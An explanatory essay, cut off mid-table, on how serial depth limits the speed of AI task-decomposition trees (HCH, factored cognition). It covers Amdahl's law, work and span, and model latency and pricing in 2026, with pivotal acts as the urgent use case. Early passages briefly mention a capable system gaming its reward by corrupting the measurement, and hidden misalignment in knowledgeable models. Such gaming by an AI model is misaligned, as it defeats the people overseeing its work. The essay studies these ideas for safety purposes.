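# Serial depth and wall-clock time in deep task-decomposition trees

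## Task trees, and why their speed matters

A task tree is a large task split into subtasks, which are split again until each piece is easy enough to do directly. AI safety researchers have discussed such trees since at least 2016 as a way to get difficult work out of AI systems that are individually limited. A weak system can do each small piece, and a person or another model can check it. One drawback is the time it takes. Many pieces can run at once on separate machines, but some cannot start until others have finished, and adding machines does not shorten that wait. The delay is an inconvenience for most uses, but it would matter much more for an urgent job, such as a single decisive act that has to succeed before somebody else builds a dangerous system.

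### A small tree

Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could support careful reasoning, gives an everyday example in its essay *The spectrum* (2022). Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. They first clarify the question (what kind of iron, what benefit they hope for), then search for papers. They check whether each paper studied a similar question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough. They throw out the papers that fail and summarise the rest.

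Suppose the search finds twenty papers. The whole question, at the top of the tree, splits into 23 subtasks: clarifying, searching, assessing each of the twenty papers, and writing a summary. A task's fan-out is the number of subtasks it splits into, so the fan-out is 23 at the top and three at each paper. Leaves are tasks that aren't split any further. There are 63 here, and 60 of them are checks on papers. Nesting depth is the number of levels of splitting between the whole task and a leaf. It is two for a check (the question into papers, a paper into checks) and one for the search.

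Suppose, for simplicity, that every leaf takes one minute and that handing out and collecting the work takes no time. A person working alone needs 63 minutes for the whole job. With sixty helpers, all the checks happen at once, and wall-clock time, the time that passes in the world however many workers are busy, falls to four minutes: one to clarify, one to search, one for the sixty checks and one to summarise. Throughput, the workers' combined output per unit of time, rises during the checking stage from one check a minute to sixty. Latency, the time from asking for one result to having it, is still one minute for each check.

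So sixty times as many staff produce the answer about sixteen times sooner, and adding another thousand helpers would not make it any faster. The search can't start until the question is clear, and the papers can't be summarised until someone has assessed them. The longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, called the critical path, determines the minimum time.

In Ought's procedure, if no paper passes the checks, the person relaxes the question and searches again. Each extra round adds at least one search and one set of checks to the wall-clock time, and nobody can predict how many rounds there will be. A designer can lay out the tree in advance, or the system can split tasks as it reaches them, which Ought prefers for large problems. If the system splits tasks as it goes, deciding how to split them is itself a subtask that takes time.

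### Why safety researchers wanted trees

The original motive for task trees was to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, and had little to do with speed. Developers commonly train a system by rating its output and adjusting the system towards whatever earns higher ratings, which works as long as somebody can tell good output from bad. When nobody can, developers can use a stand-in that is easier to measure, but the system may then perform poorly or become misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its designers intended. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification instead, which combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for a harder problem and builds upwards from there. In the paper's experiments, the method learned complex behaviours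 without any outside reward, but the tasks were algorithmic problems, which are a long way from open-ended work such as research or strategy.

Ought made a broader case for supervising the process by which a system reaches an answer, rather than the outcome. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the modules. Ought argued that AI systems built from understandable pieces could earn trust in the same way. Such systems would be more helpful with questions whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over several decades. Supervising each step would also remove an incentive to cheat, at least in principle. A sufficiently capable system whose training rewards only results that look good may find it easier to corrupt the measurement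 than to do the job.

Ought expected hidden misalignment to be most likely in models that hold extensive knowledge their supervisors lack. A component with little computing power and memory has less room for such knowledge, so on this view it is less worrying if a check fails, as well as easier to check.

Ought acknowledged that developers can improve a system on almost any single measure by training all its parts together for the final result, but the parts then no longer have separate meanings that a person could inspect. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already displaced the more structured ones.

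Recent papers still discuss the idea. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a reasoning model to produce subtasks simple enough for an aligned, human-level AI to solve and judge, which keeps people, or that AI standing in for them, at the centre of the process. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for research tasks that are hard to supervise, in which people check the easier subtasks and their judgements pass up the tree to the main task. It also gives two reasons to doubt that existing schemes can handle such tasks: the subtasks will still require judgement, and no current protocol can recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated with one another. For instance, if ten sub-answers all rest on the same mistaken assumption, treating them as independent evidence will make the final answer look much safer than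 it is.

### Factored cognition and HCH

Ought used the term factored cognition for breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks, each done by someone who does not know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who are as able and motivated as you are and also get 15 minutes each. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought asked what abilities such a process could achieve and which tasks, if any, would remain beyond it. A later primer, also titled *Factored Cognition*, connects the idea to large language models, whose reasoning becomes explicit and easier for people to supervise once a program spells out how to break a task down.

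A single layer of assistants contributes 25 hours of thinking. Two layers contain 10,100 assistants and contribute 2,525 hours, and the person at the top still has an answer within 15 minutes. This is true only because the thought experiment stipulates that the assistants, which each have 15 minutes of subjective time, run so much faster than the person asking that every answer arrives immediately. Latency is set to zero because the thought experiment is about what a tree could work out.

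Paul Christiano described a more abstract version in a short post of January 2016, republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to consult. Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, explained the motivation on the podcast AXRP (2021). She said that one way to model a good answer is as the answer a person would give with more time and resources, and that letting the person put sub-questions to copies of themselves is one way to specify what "more" means. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, but said that it had plenty of problems.

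HCH is an ideal that nobody could build as stated. Christiano also defined versions that might be buildable, including one in which a prediction algorithm estimates what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. Such a version cannot be more capable than its prediction algorithm.

A reader of the post asked how the recursion ever ends if every Hugh can pass the question on. The commenter Vaniver agreed that this strategy fails, since it builds an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. A better strategy is for Hugh to answer what he can and split only what is too complicated. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each separately. The copy working on A might want three smaller lemmas, and the copy given the first of those might prove it directly. Once the results come back, the copy working on A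 either writes a conclusion or sends out a new round of questions. Vaniver added that separate branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because copies in different parts of the tree don't communicate.

Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed a finite version of such a tree, with ten levels of people who each have one day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other references to large documents as well as plain text. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was less optimistic too, because one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

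That tree has a fan-out of ten and a nesting depth of nine, and it contains about 1.1 billion people, who together spend some three million years thinking. The definition of HCH fixes how long each person thinks, but not how long anyone waits for an answer. If everyone asks all ten questions at once, the person at the top could have an answer after ten days. If everyone needs each answer before they can frame the next question, it takes the full three million years. Rafael Harth, commenting on the same post, identified the assumption that hides this difference, which is that time has to freeze for a person in HCH whenever they consult the tree below, until the answer is ready.

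Whether a tree of this kind could think well enough is a separate dispute. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, recounts that Christiano had described to him people who each live for a single day, pass questions to one another, and have no view of the whole. Yudkowsky doubted that workers who could get from arithmetic to algebra in their one day would ever together invent a technique that depends on really understanding calculus. If they did, he argued, they would be operating a larger machine that none of them understood, and their good intentions would not carry over to it.

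Christiano accepted that combining well-meaning agents does not guarantee a well-meaning whole. He aimed to build weaker agents free of dangerous optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. He thought the real disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Eight years later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still reports that some tasks do not decompose cleanly, and that splitting tasks causes failures when subtasks are under-specified or lose their context. Even if Christiano turns out to be right, a tree that produces good answers might still be slow.

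### Pivotal acts

Speed would matter most for what safety researchers call a pivotal act, an action that changes the world enough to end the period in which unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) uses the term more narrowly, for a very large task done with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The task is done while few groups have an AGI, and it prevents anyone else from building an unaligned one that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He does not recommend doing this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. The essay *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* uses the term in much the same sense, for a single large act that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one, but it favours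 reaching the safer path through many smaller acts by many people and institutions.

A weak pivotal act is one that a limited, safer system could perform. In *AGI Ruin*, the system must be passively safe, meaning harmless because it cannot do much. The act must still be strong enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and it must be something people cannot already do without AI. Yudkowsky set out these conditions to deny that any act meets them.

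A tree of weak systems looks like a candidate because the whole might be able to carry out the act without any single piece needing enough ability to be dangerous. People or trusted models could also check the pieces one by one, which they could not do with a single powerful system whose reasoning they could not follow.

Any such act would have a window, the calendar time within which people must finish the act for it to have its effect. Suppose the people attempting it have all the computing power they can use but little time. Does splitting the task into a deep tree make the act too slow?

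## How the critical path limits speedup

A deep tree can be fast because the time it takes depends mainly on how many subtasks have to wait for one another, and much less on how many levels it has. Computer scientists worked out the arithmetic for parallel computers long before anyone built trees of AI systems. The same arithmetic applies to these trees because it depends only on how long each step takes and which steps must wait. In *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) draw a job for language models as a graph, with a node for each call to a model or an ordinary program and an arrow wherever one node needs another's output. A weather simulation can be drawn as the same kind of graph.

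### Amdahl's law

The best-known limit on parallel computing comes from Amdahl (1967), which defended single fast processors against proposals to link many processors together. Programs of the day spent about 40% of their instructions on what Amdahl called data management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. With between a seventh and a fifth of the job still running in sequence, parallel processing could make the whole job at most five to seven times faster.

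His paper contained no equations, but the argument fits in one. Suppose a job takes one machine one unit of time, and a fraction p of it can spread evenly over N machines. That part then takes p/N, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

In the question about iron supplements, 60 of the 63 minutes go to checks that can run at the same time, so the parallel fraction p is about 95%. Twenty helpers finish the checks in three minutes and the whole job in six, which is 10.5 times faster than one person. The other three minutes remain however many helpers are added, so the speedup S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 21 here. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that real teams of language models fall short of Amdahl's limit even on highly parallel tasks.

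For the iron question, the greatest possible speedup is 15.75, not the 21 given by Amdahl's formula. The formula assumes that any number of helpers can share the checks, so that with enough helpers the checks would take no time. But a single check takes a minute regardless of the number of helpers, so the job takes at least four minutes. Finding the correct limit requires looking at the individual steps and what each one waits for.

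### Work and span

The work of a job, written T₁, is the total time all its pieces would take one after another. The span, written T∞, is the time the critical path takes. The subscripts give the number of machines, one for T₁ and unlimited for T∞. For the iron question, the work is 63 minutes and the span is 4 minutes.

These two numbers set lower limits on how long the job takes on P machines. P machines do at most P minutes of work in a minute, so the job takes at least T₁/P. It also takes at least T∞, since a limited number of machines cannot finish sooner than an unlimited number. In *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a lecture for programmers, Chen (2025) calls these limits the work law and the span law.

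The span law also limits speedup to T₁/T∞, because speedup is T₁ divided by the time taken, and the time taken is never less than T∞. This ratio equals the average amount of work per minute of the critical path. In the iron question it is 63/4, or 15.75. Amdahl's ceiling is a special case, as *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* points out. If a fraction 1 − p of the work must run in sequence, the span is at least (1 − p) × T₁, so the speedup is at most 1/(1 − p).

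Brent proved in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) that real schedules can come close to the lower limits on running time. If a computation has q operations and takes t steps with unlimited processors, p processors can do it within t + (q − t)/p steps. For each step in which s operations run together on unlimited processors, p processors need s/p steps, rounded up. Adding these counts over all t steps gives the result.

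A slightly looser form of this limit is T₁/P + T∞. It holds for any schedule that never leaves a machine idle while a step is ready to run. Chen proves it by dividing the running time into two kinds of minute:

- In some minutes all P machines are busy. Each of these uses up P minutes of work, so there are at most T₁/P of them.
- In the remaining minutes at least one machine is idle, so every step that is ready must already be running. That includes the next step on the longest remaining chain, which gets a minute shorter. There are therefore at most T∞ of these minutes.

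With twenty helpers, the iron question must take between four minutes (the span) and 7.15 minutes (63/20 + 4). It takes six. The sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one, so a schedule of this kind never takes more than twice as long as the best possible schedule. This guarantee is useful because finding the best schedule for a large job is computationally intractable. People with an urgent task and plenty of machines also gain little from clever scheduling, because once T₁/P is negligible, the job takes about as long as its span.

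### Letting the task grow

About twenty years after Amdahl's paper, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors and obtained speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016. The programs spent 0.4% to 0.8% of their time on serial parts, and at those fractions Amdahl's formula allows speedups of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained the difference. People with a bigger computer rarely run the same problem on it. They choose a finer grid or simulate more steps, and they keep going until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the job grows with the machine, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays roughly the same. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long one processor would need for the enlarged problem. If s′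 is the fraction of the parallel run that goes on serial parts, one processor would need s′ + (1 − s′) × N times as long, which gives

Scaled speedup = N + (1 − N) × s′

With 1,024 processors and s′ at 0.4%, this comes to 1,020.

Both laws are correct, but they apply to different questions. Suppose the search for papers on iron returns 2,000, and 6,000 helpers can check them. The answer still takes four minutes. One person would need 6,003 minutes, so the scaled speedup is about 1,500, roughly a hundred times what it was with twenty papers.

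Gustafson remarked that people run a fixed problem on different numbers of processors only "when doing academic research", but urgent tasks are another exception. The people doing an urgent task need one particular thing done in a limited time, and buying more machines does not give them more time. They could use the extra machines to improve the result, by reading more evidence or trying several plans side by side, and that might be well worth doing, but it would not produce the result any sooner.

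*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) draws the same distinction for people who work with AI agents. In Liang's model, the serial part of a task is the share of decisions that agents cannot predict and a person has to make. Under Gustafson's law, more routine work gets done in the same time, while the decisions that need a person take as long as before. Treating all those decisions as serial is a worst case, since several people could share some of them, and Liang allows for this when modelling teams.

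### Sibling chains

In the iron question, subtasks wait for one another only at the top of the tree, and the three checks on each paper can run at the same time. In many tasks, subtasks at lower levels also depend on one another. For example, an engineer has to design a part before testing it, and both the design and the testing may contain steps that must happen in order. Subtasks of the same parent form a sibling chain when each needs the previous one's answer.

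Suppose that every node above the leaves splits into the same number of subtasks and that k of these form a sibling chain. The others can run alongside the chain, and they finish before it does, or at the same moment if k is 1. A leaf takes time L. Every other node takes time c to split its task and combine the answers. Write T(d) for the span of a tree with nesting depth d. A tree of depth zero is a single leaf, so T(0) = L. For anything deeper, the top node spends c on its own work and waits for k subtrees in turn, each one level shallower than the whole:

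T(d) = k × T(d − 1) + c

Applying this rule repeatedly gives kL + c for one level of splitting, k²L + kc + c for two, and in general

T(d) = kᵈ × L + c × (1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ⁻¹)

If k is 1, no subtask waits for a sibling, and the span is L + dc, so each extra level adds only c. If k is 2 or more, each extra level multiplies the span by roughly k. The top node waits for k children to run one after another, and each child waits for its own k children in the same way, so by the bottom of the tree kᵈ leaves must run in sequence.

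Take a tree with a fan-out of 10 and a nesting depth of 6. It has a million leaves and 111,111 nodes above them. Let each leaf take ten minutes and each higher node six minutes. The work is then 10,666,666 minutes, or about 20.3 years. The span depends on k:

| Subtasks in each chain (k) | Leaves on the critical path | Span | Greatest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46 minutes | about 232,000 |
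| 2 | 64 | 17 hours | about 10,500 |
| 3 | 729 | 6.6 days | about 1,130 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 125 days | 59 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 20.3 years | 1 |

All five trees contain the same pieces and have a nesting depth of six, but the first would deliver 20 years' worth of work in less than an hour, while adding machines wouldn't speed up the last at all. Serial depth, the number of steps on the critical path, rises from 7 with no chains to 127 when k is 2 and 1,093 when k is 3 (counting a node's splitting and combining as one step).

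A seventh level of splitting multiplies the work by ten, to about 203 years. The span grows by six minutes without chains, doubles to 34 hours with chains of two, and triples to almost 20 days with chains of three.

The same arithmetic gives times between ten days and three million years for cousin_it's tree of people. The tree takes 2.8 years if just two of each person's ten questions have to go in order, and 81 years if three do.

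A large speedup doesn't necessarily mean that a tree suits an urgent task. With chains of two, the critical path contains less than 0.01% of the work, so the tree could run about 10,000 times faster on enough machines. It would still take 17 hours, because the total work is 20 years. Raising the fan-out from 10 to 20 while keeping the chains at two increases the work to about 1,255 years and the maximum speedup to about 650,000, but the span remains 17 hours. As in Gustafson's law, the speedup rises because the amount of parallel work grows.

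The span also matters little until there are enough machines that the work, divided among them, takes about as long as the span. With ten thousand machines, the work takes 17.8 hours. The tree without chains finishes in 17.8 to 18.5 hours, and the tree with chains of two in 17.8 to 34.7 hours, so the chains at most double the time. With a million machines, the tree without chains takes less than an hour, but the tree with chains still takes 17. Chen advises programmers who want to keep all their processors busy to aim for ten times as much parallelism as they have processors. For the tree with chains of two, that means using about a thousand machines, which would finish within 8.1 days. Somebody in a hurry would use far more machines and accept that most would be idle most of the time.

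Past that point, only a shorter critical path helps. Doubling machine speed halves every span in the table, but cutting the chains from three to two shortens the job much more, from 6.6 days to 17 hours. Amdahl similarly concluded from his own figures that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

### How far the assumptions hold

#### Equal chains at every level

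Real tasks will not have chains of the same length at every level. When the length varies, the number of leaves on the critical path is the product of the chain lengths at each level. Six levels with chains of two put 64 leaves on the critical path. Three levels with chains of three and three with chains of one, where no subtask waits for another, put only 27 there, although the average length is still two. A few levels without waiting therefore shorten the critical path a great deal.

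The span also depends on where the chains are. Suppose only one level of the example tree has a chain, and all ten subtasks there must run in order. The span is 136 minutes if that level is at the bottom and 406 minutes if it is at the top. The critical path includes ten leaves in both cases, but with the chain at the top it also includes ten rounds of all the splitting and combining beneath that level.

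Chain length can also vary between branches. Averages then underestimate the total time, because a parent has to wait for its slowest branch. Suppose nine of the top node's ten subtasks contain no chains and the tenth has chains of three at every level. The nine finish after 40 minutes, but the whole task takes 2.2 days because of the tenth.

The recurrence also assumes that a subtask cannot start until its predecessor has finished its whole answer. If the subtask needs only an early part of that answer, it can start sooner and the true span is shorter. In this respect the figures in the table are too pessimistic.

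#### Fixed node times

The example assumes that every leaf takes ten minutes and every higher node takes six. Actual times vary, which tends to lengthen the span because a parent has to wait for the slowest subtask it needs.

The six minutes for a higher node should also depend on the fan-out. Chen warns programmers against starting many small pieces from a single loop, because handing them out one after another creates another serial chain. If a single parent handed out a million leaves at one second each, the last leaf would not start for eleven and a half days. Some nesting therefore saves time. In the example tree, each parent hands out only ten subtasks, so at one second each, handing out delays any leaf by at most a minute in total.

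For the same reason, a designer can't eliminate sibling chains just by removing levels. Suppose the example tree has chains of two, and the designer merges each pair of levels into one, giving a fan-out of 100 and a nesting depth of three. A chain of two children, each with its own chain of two, becomes a chain of four. The critical path still contains 64 leaves, and the span falls from 17 hours to 12.8 only because there are fewer rounds of splitting and combining. That saving assumes that a parent can manage 100 subtasks in the six minutes it used to spend on ten.

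#### Free communication

Brent explicitly ignored the time processors take to fetch data and communicate, which is a serious omission for AI agents. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye et al., 2026) identifies two sources of overhead that parallel agents have and a single agent avoids. Workers spend time rebuilding context that the agent in charge already had, and someone has to reconcile results that do not fit together, such as sections of a program that follow different naming conventions. A group of independent subtasks therefore takes as long as the slowest subtask plus this overhead. Running the group in parallel makes sense only if that total is less than the time needed to do the subtasks one after another.

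In the example, ten independent leaves run in parallel take 16 minutes, including splitting and combining, while one worker doing them in turn takes 100. If each leaf took one minute, the times would be seven minutes and ten, and three more minutes lost to confusion would erase the gain. A programmer would then make the pieces larger, but someone who split the task for safety has less freedom to do so.

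Communication delays of this kind add to c, and sibling chains multiply them. One extra minute at every higher node adds six minutes to the span of the example tree with no chains, 63 minutes with chains of two and about six hours with chains of three. If communication doubled c to 12 minutes, the three spans would rise to 82 minutes, 23 hours and 8.1 days.

A variant of Amdahl's law treats co-ordination as a loss of efficiency instead. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, add an orchestration efficiency E, which is 1 if co-ordination costs nothing and lower otherwise:

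S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/(N × E))

If the parallel fraction p of a task is 80% and the efficiency E is 0.8, a team of N = 16 agents gives a speedup of 3.81, compared with 4 under Amdahl's law. Both formulas have a ceiling of 5. If E stays at 0.8 as the team grows, a team needs 25% more agents for the same result, which is no obstacle when computing power is plentiful. If E falls as the team grows, each added agent helps less, and if E falls in proportion to 1/N, added agents don't help. The paper presents the formula as a rough guide that nobody has yet validated. It also warns that one observed speedup cannot reveal the values of p, N and E separately, so fitting the formula to a single success would not show that it is correct.

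Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, separate the kinds of loss more carefully. They trained a language model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. In their formula, the time a team takes, relative to one agent working alone, is

(1 − p) + p/(N × φ × ρ) + d

Here φ is the share of agents' time spent on the task itself, ρ is the share of parallel work that is useful rather than duplicated or spoiled, and d is co-ordination delay that does not overlap with any work. Adding agents can make up for a low φ or ρ, provided these do not fall too fast as the team grows, but it cannot reduce d, which is not divided by the number of agents. If d is as large as p, no team is faster than a single agent.

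Zarov and colleagues also compare two ways of arranging a team, assuming that each link between two agents takes up a fixed fraction of both agents' time. If every agent talks to every other, each newcomer adds a link to every existing member, so a large enough team spends all its time on co-ordination. In a reporting tree, the number of links is always one less than the number of agents, so the average share of time spent on co-ordination levels off at twice the fraction that one link takes. In the trained organisations, co-ordination took 12.0% of working time when the chief executive could hire one specialist, 26.7% with four and 30.4% with eight. The tree formula fitted these results well, with each link taking about 16% of an agent's time, while the formula for a fully connected team fitted worse than a flat line.

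Data from nine agents is weak evidence about a tree with a million leaves, and the comparison between the two formulas depends on counting all use of the team's shared archive as co-ordination. The average also doesn't show the load on the agent at the top. If eight specialists reported directly to the chief executive at 16% per link, the chief executive would need about 130% of its time to deal with them. In practice the specialists spent only 1% to 3% of their time dealing with the chief executive and, in the larger teams, up to 12% dealing with one another. In a strict task tree, siblings do not talk to each other, so anything they need to settle must go through their parent, where it adds to c.

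## How long one node takes, and why the slowest counts

The spans of the example tree are based on assumed times of ten minutes for a leaf and six for every other node. A node that makes one short call to a language model takes seconds, while one that runs a long test can take hours.

### Four parts of a node's latency

A request may first queue for a free machine. The model then reads the prompt and writes its answer, and in many tasks it also waits for tools, such as a search engine or a test runner. Queues matter least to people with all the computing power they can use, but commercial services limit how many requests a customer can send.

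Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together because the whole prompt is available from the start. It has to write its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the time to read a short prompt as roughly constant and the time to write an answer as proportional to its length.

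Logs from a working system are consistent with this. *AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports on 72 calls to a small OpenAI model in a program that helps researchers review scientific papers. The 95th percentile in the table is the time within which 95% of calls finished.

| Type of call | Calls | Mean prompt (tokens) | Mean answer (tokens) | Mean latency | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum |
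|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a project's aims | 14 | 334 | 299 | 9.0 s | 6.4 s | 23.6 s | 23.6 s |
| Write search queries | 14 | 421 | 681 | 18.9 s | 15.4 s | 47.1 s | 47.1 s |
| Score a paper | 44 | 1,559 | 898 | 25.4 s | 22.0 s | 48.7 s | 58.1 s |

Mean latency divided by mean answer length is 28 to 30 milliseconds per token for all three types, even though the scoring prompts were more than four times as long as the prompts for extracting aims. At these lengths, writing the answer takes nearly all of the time.

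A node that writes 2,000 tokens takes about 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 2 seconds at 1,000. In the example tree with chains of two, the critical path contains 127 nodes. If each is a 2,000-token call, the span is 85 minutes at the lower speed and just over four minutes at the higher one. With chains of three, the span is 12 hours at the lower speed and 36 minutes at the higher one.

Time spent running tools can cancel much of this gain. Chen and colleagues leave out the time ordinary programs take, which was negligible in their tasks, such as counting and sorting. But in software engineering, a node might write 2,000 tokens and then run tests for five minutes. Making the model twenty times faster shortens that node only from 340 seconds to 302. Even short waits matter once the model is fast. Ten exchanges with a remote server at a tenth of a second each add one second, which is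 2.5% of a 40-second node but half of a 2-second one. Leaves that need physical work can take far longer than any of these.

### Why extra chips barely speed up one answer

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) from its memory. Erdil (2025) calculates in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that an Nvidia H100 chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that filled the memory could write at most 41 tokens per second.

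The arithmetic for one token takes far less time than reading the parameters. The chip can use each parameter it reads for many requests at once, so operators process requests in batches. By Erdil's formula, using the H100's nominal specifications, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at a batch size of about 300. Serving 300 people instead of one multiplies total throughput by 300, but each person still gets 41 tokens per second.

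Spreading the model over several chips does speed up a single answer, because each chip reads only a share of the parameters. However, a model consists of layers that run in order, and the chips have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer before they can go on. Each exchange takes a few microseconds, and longer when more chips take part. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the simplest version of Erdil's formula for n chips comes to

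time per token = 0.64 ms × (√n − 1) + 42 ms / n

The first term is the time for exchanges and the second is the time for reading. A single chip, if it could hold the model, would generate 24 tokens per second. Twenty-six chips would generate 234, the maximum. With a hundred chips, the exchanges take so long that the speed falls to 162. A single node therefore has its own critical path, which adding chips beyond 26 does not shorten. An operator with a hundred chips should instead run four copies of the model on 25 chips each, which gives four times the throughput of one such copy and keeps the speed of each answer near its peak.

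This version leaves out several delays. Erdil's fuller model estimates that the same Llama model, with its parameters compressed to one byte each, can generate a single answer at up to 152 tokens per second on the H100. The maximum on the V100, which is two generations older, is 105, so the newer chip is only 45% faster. Faster memory alone also brings limited gains. Groq's chips had up to 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth, but in 2024 they served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest Nvidia-based service, because the chips still had to exchange data.

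Software helps more. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them all in a single pass. Erdil estimates that this can double the speed for the same cost.

Using a smaller model also helps. Among models that use all their parameters for every token, a rule of thumb is that one with four times as many parameters writes half as fast. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. This favours task trees, because a small model can answer the easy leaves faster. If a model a sixteenth of the size can do the leaves, it writes about four times as fast, so the tree could have up to four times as many leaves on its critical path before it lost the time saved.

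Parents can take longer because they may have to read a lot of text. For each token it writes, a model reads its parameters and a stored record of the text so far. With 100,000 tokens of text, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 gigabytes of this record per token, which requests in a batch cannot share the way they share the parameters. A parent that receives its children's full working instead of short answers will therefore have more to read and also write more slowly.

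### Speeds and prices in late 2026

The most capable models write at around 50 tokens per second. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a speed of 62 for the model of that name, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The firm measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once at 54 and once at 45, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 53. At these speeds, a 2,000-token node takes 32 to 44 seconds.

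According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, customers can pay more to run some Claude models up to 2.5 times faster with no loss of ability, which could cut a 40-second node to 16 seconds. Fast mode for Opus 5 costs $10 per million tokens of prompt and $50 per million tokens of answer, double the standard prices of $5 and $25 listed by Finout (2026), which sells cost-tracking software. When Willison (2026) reported on the first version of fast mode in February, the same speedup on an earlier Opus model cost six times the normal price.

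Anthropic calls fast mode a faster configuration but does not explain how it works. It could use smaller batches. In Erdil's model, these speed up each answer by reducing the data that chips exchange, but raise the cost because fewer customers share the chips.

Even the higher price is modest for an urgent task. The example tree has about 1.1 million nodes. If each wrote 2,000 tokens, the answers would cost about $56,000 on standard Opus 5 and $111,000 in fast mode, not counting prompts. Availability is a bigger problem than price, because fast mode has its own rate limits. A tree that starts thousands of calls at once could easily reach them, and its requests would then revert to standard speed. Anthropic also notes that fast mode produces more tokens per second once the answer has begun, but hardly affects the delay before the first token.

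Much faster models exist, but they are not the most capable ones. In one edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 had the highest output speeds, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on intelligence. A designer could use fast models for easy leaves and slower, more capable ones for the nodes that split tasks and combine answers.

The amount a model writes matters as much as its speed. Most leading models write private reasoning before they answer, and those tokens take as long to generate as any others. In a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, users of Kimi K3.1 Pro waited 145 seconds for the first token of an answer. Developers let customers choose how much a model reasons. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra took 19.2 minutes per task at its maximum setting and scored 57 on the firm's intelligence index.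 One setting lower, it took 9.4 minutes and scored 55. The lower setting saved nearly as much time as a fast mode would, at no extra charge.

### Waiting for the slowest child

A parent's waiting time depends on stragglers, subtasks that finish much later than their siblings. One scoring call in twenty took longer than 48.7 seconds. If a parent starts ten such calls at once, there is a 40% chance that at least one will take that long, and with a hundred calls the chance is over 99%.

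Mathematicians often model waiting times with the exponential distribution, in which a task that has already run for a while is no closer to finishing than one that has just begun. Suppose n children start together and each takes a mean time m. The first to finish does so after m/n on average, because any of the n might finish next. The remaining n − 1 then behave as if they had just started, so the next one finishes after a further m/(n − 1). The last child, once alone, takes another m. Adding these up gives

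expected time of the slowest = m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = m × Hₙ

Hₙ is the nth harmonic number. It rises by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in n, so a parent with a hundred children waits less than twice as long as one with ten.

AgentR's calls vary less than this model predicts. If the times for scoring a paper were exponential with a mean of 25.4 seconds, the slowest of the 44 calls would have taken about 111 seconds, but it took 58. One reason is that no scoring call finished in less than 12.7 seconds. In a model that fits much better, each call takes a fixed 12.7 seconds plus an exponential time with a mean of 12.6 seconds, and only the exponential time produces stragglers. This model predicts a median of 21.5 seconds (actual 22.0), a 95th percentile of 51 (actual 48.7) and a slowest call of 68 (actual 58).

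| Children started together | Hₙ | Expected wait for AgentR-like scoring calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 25 s |
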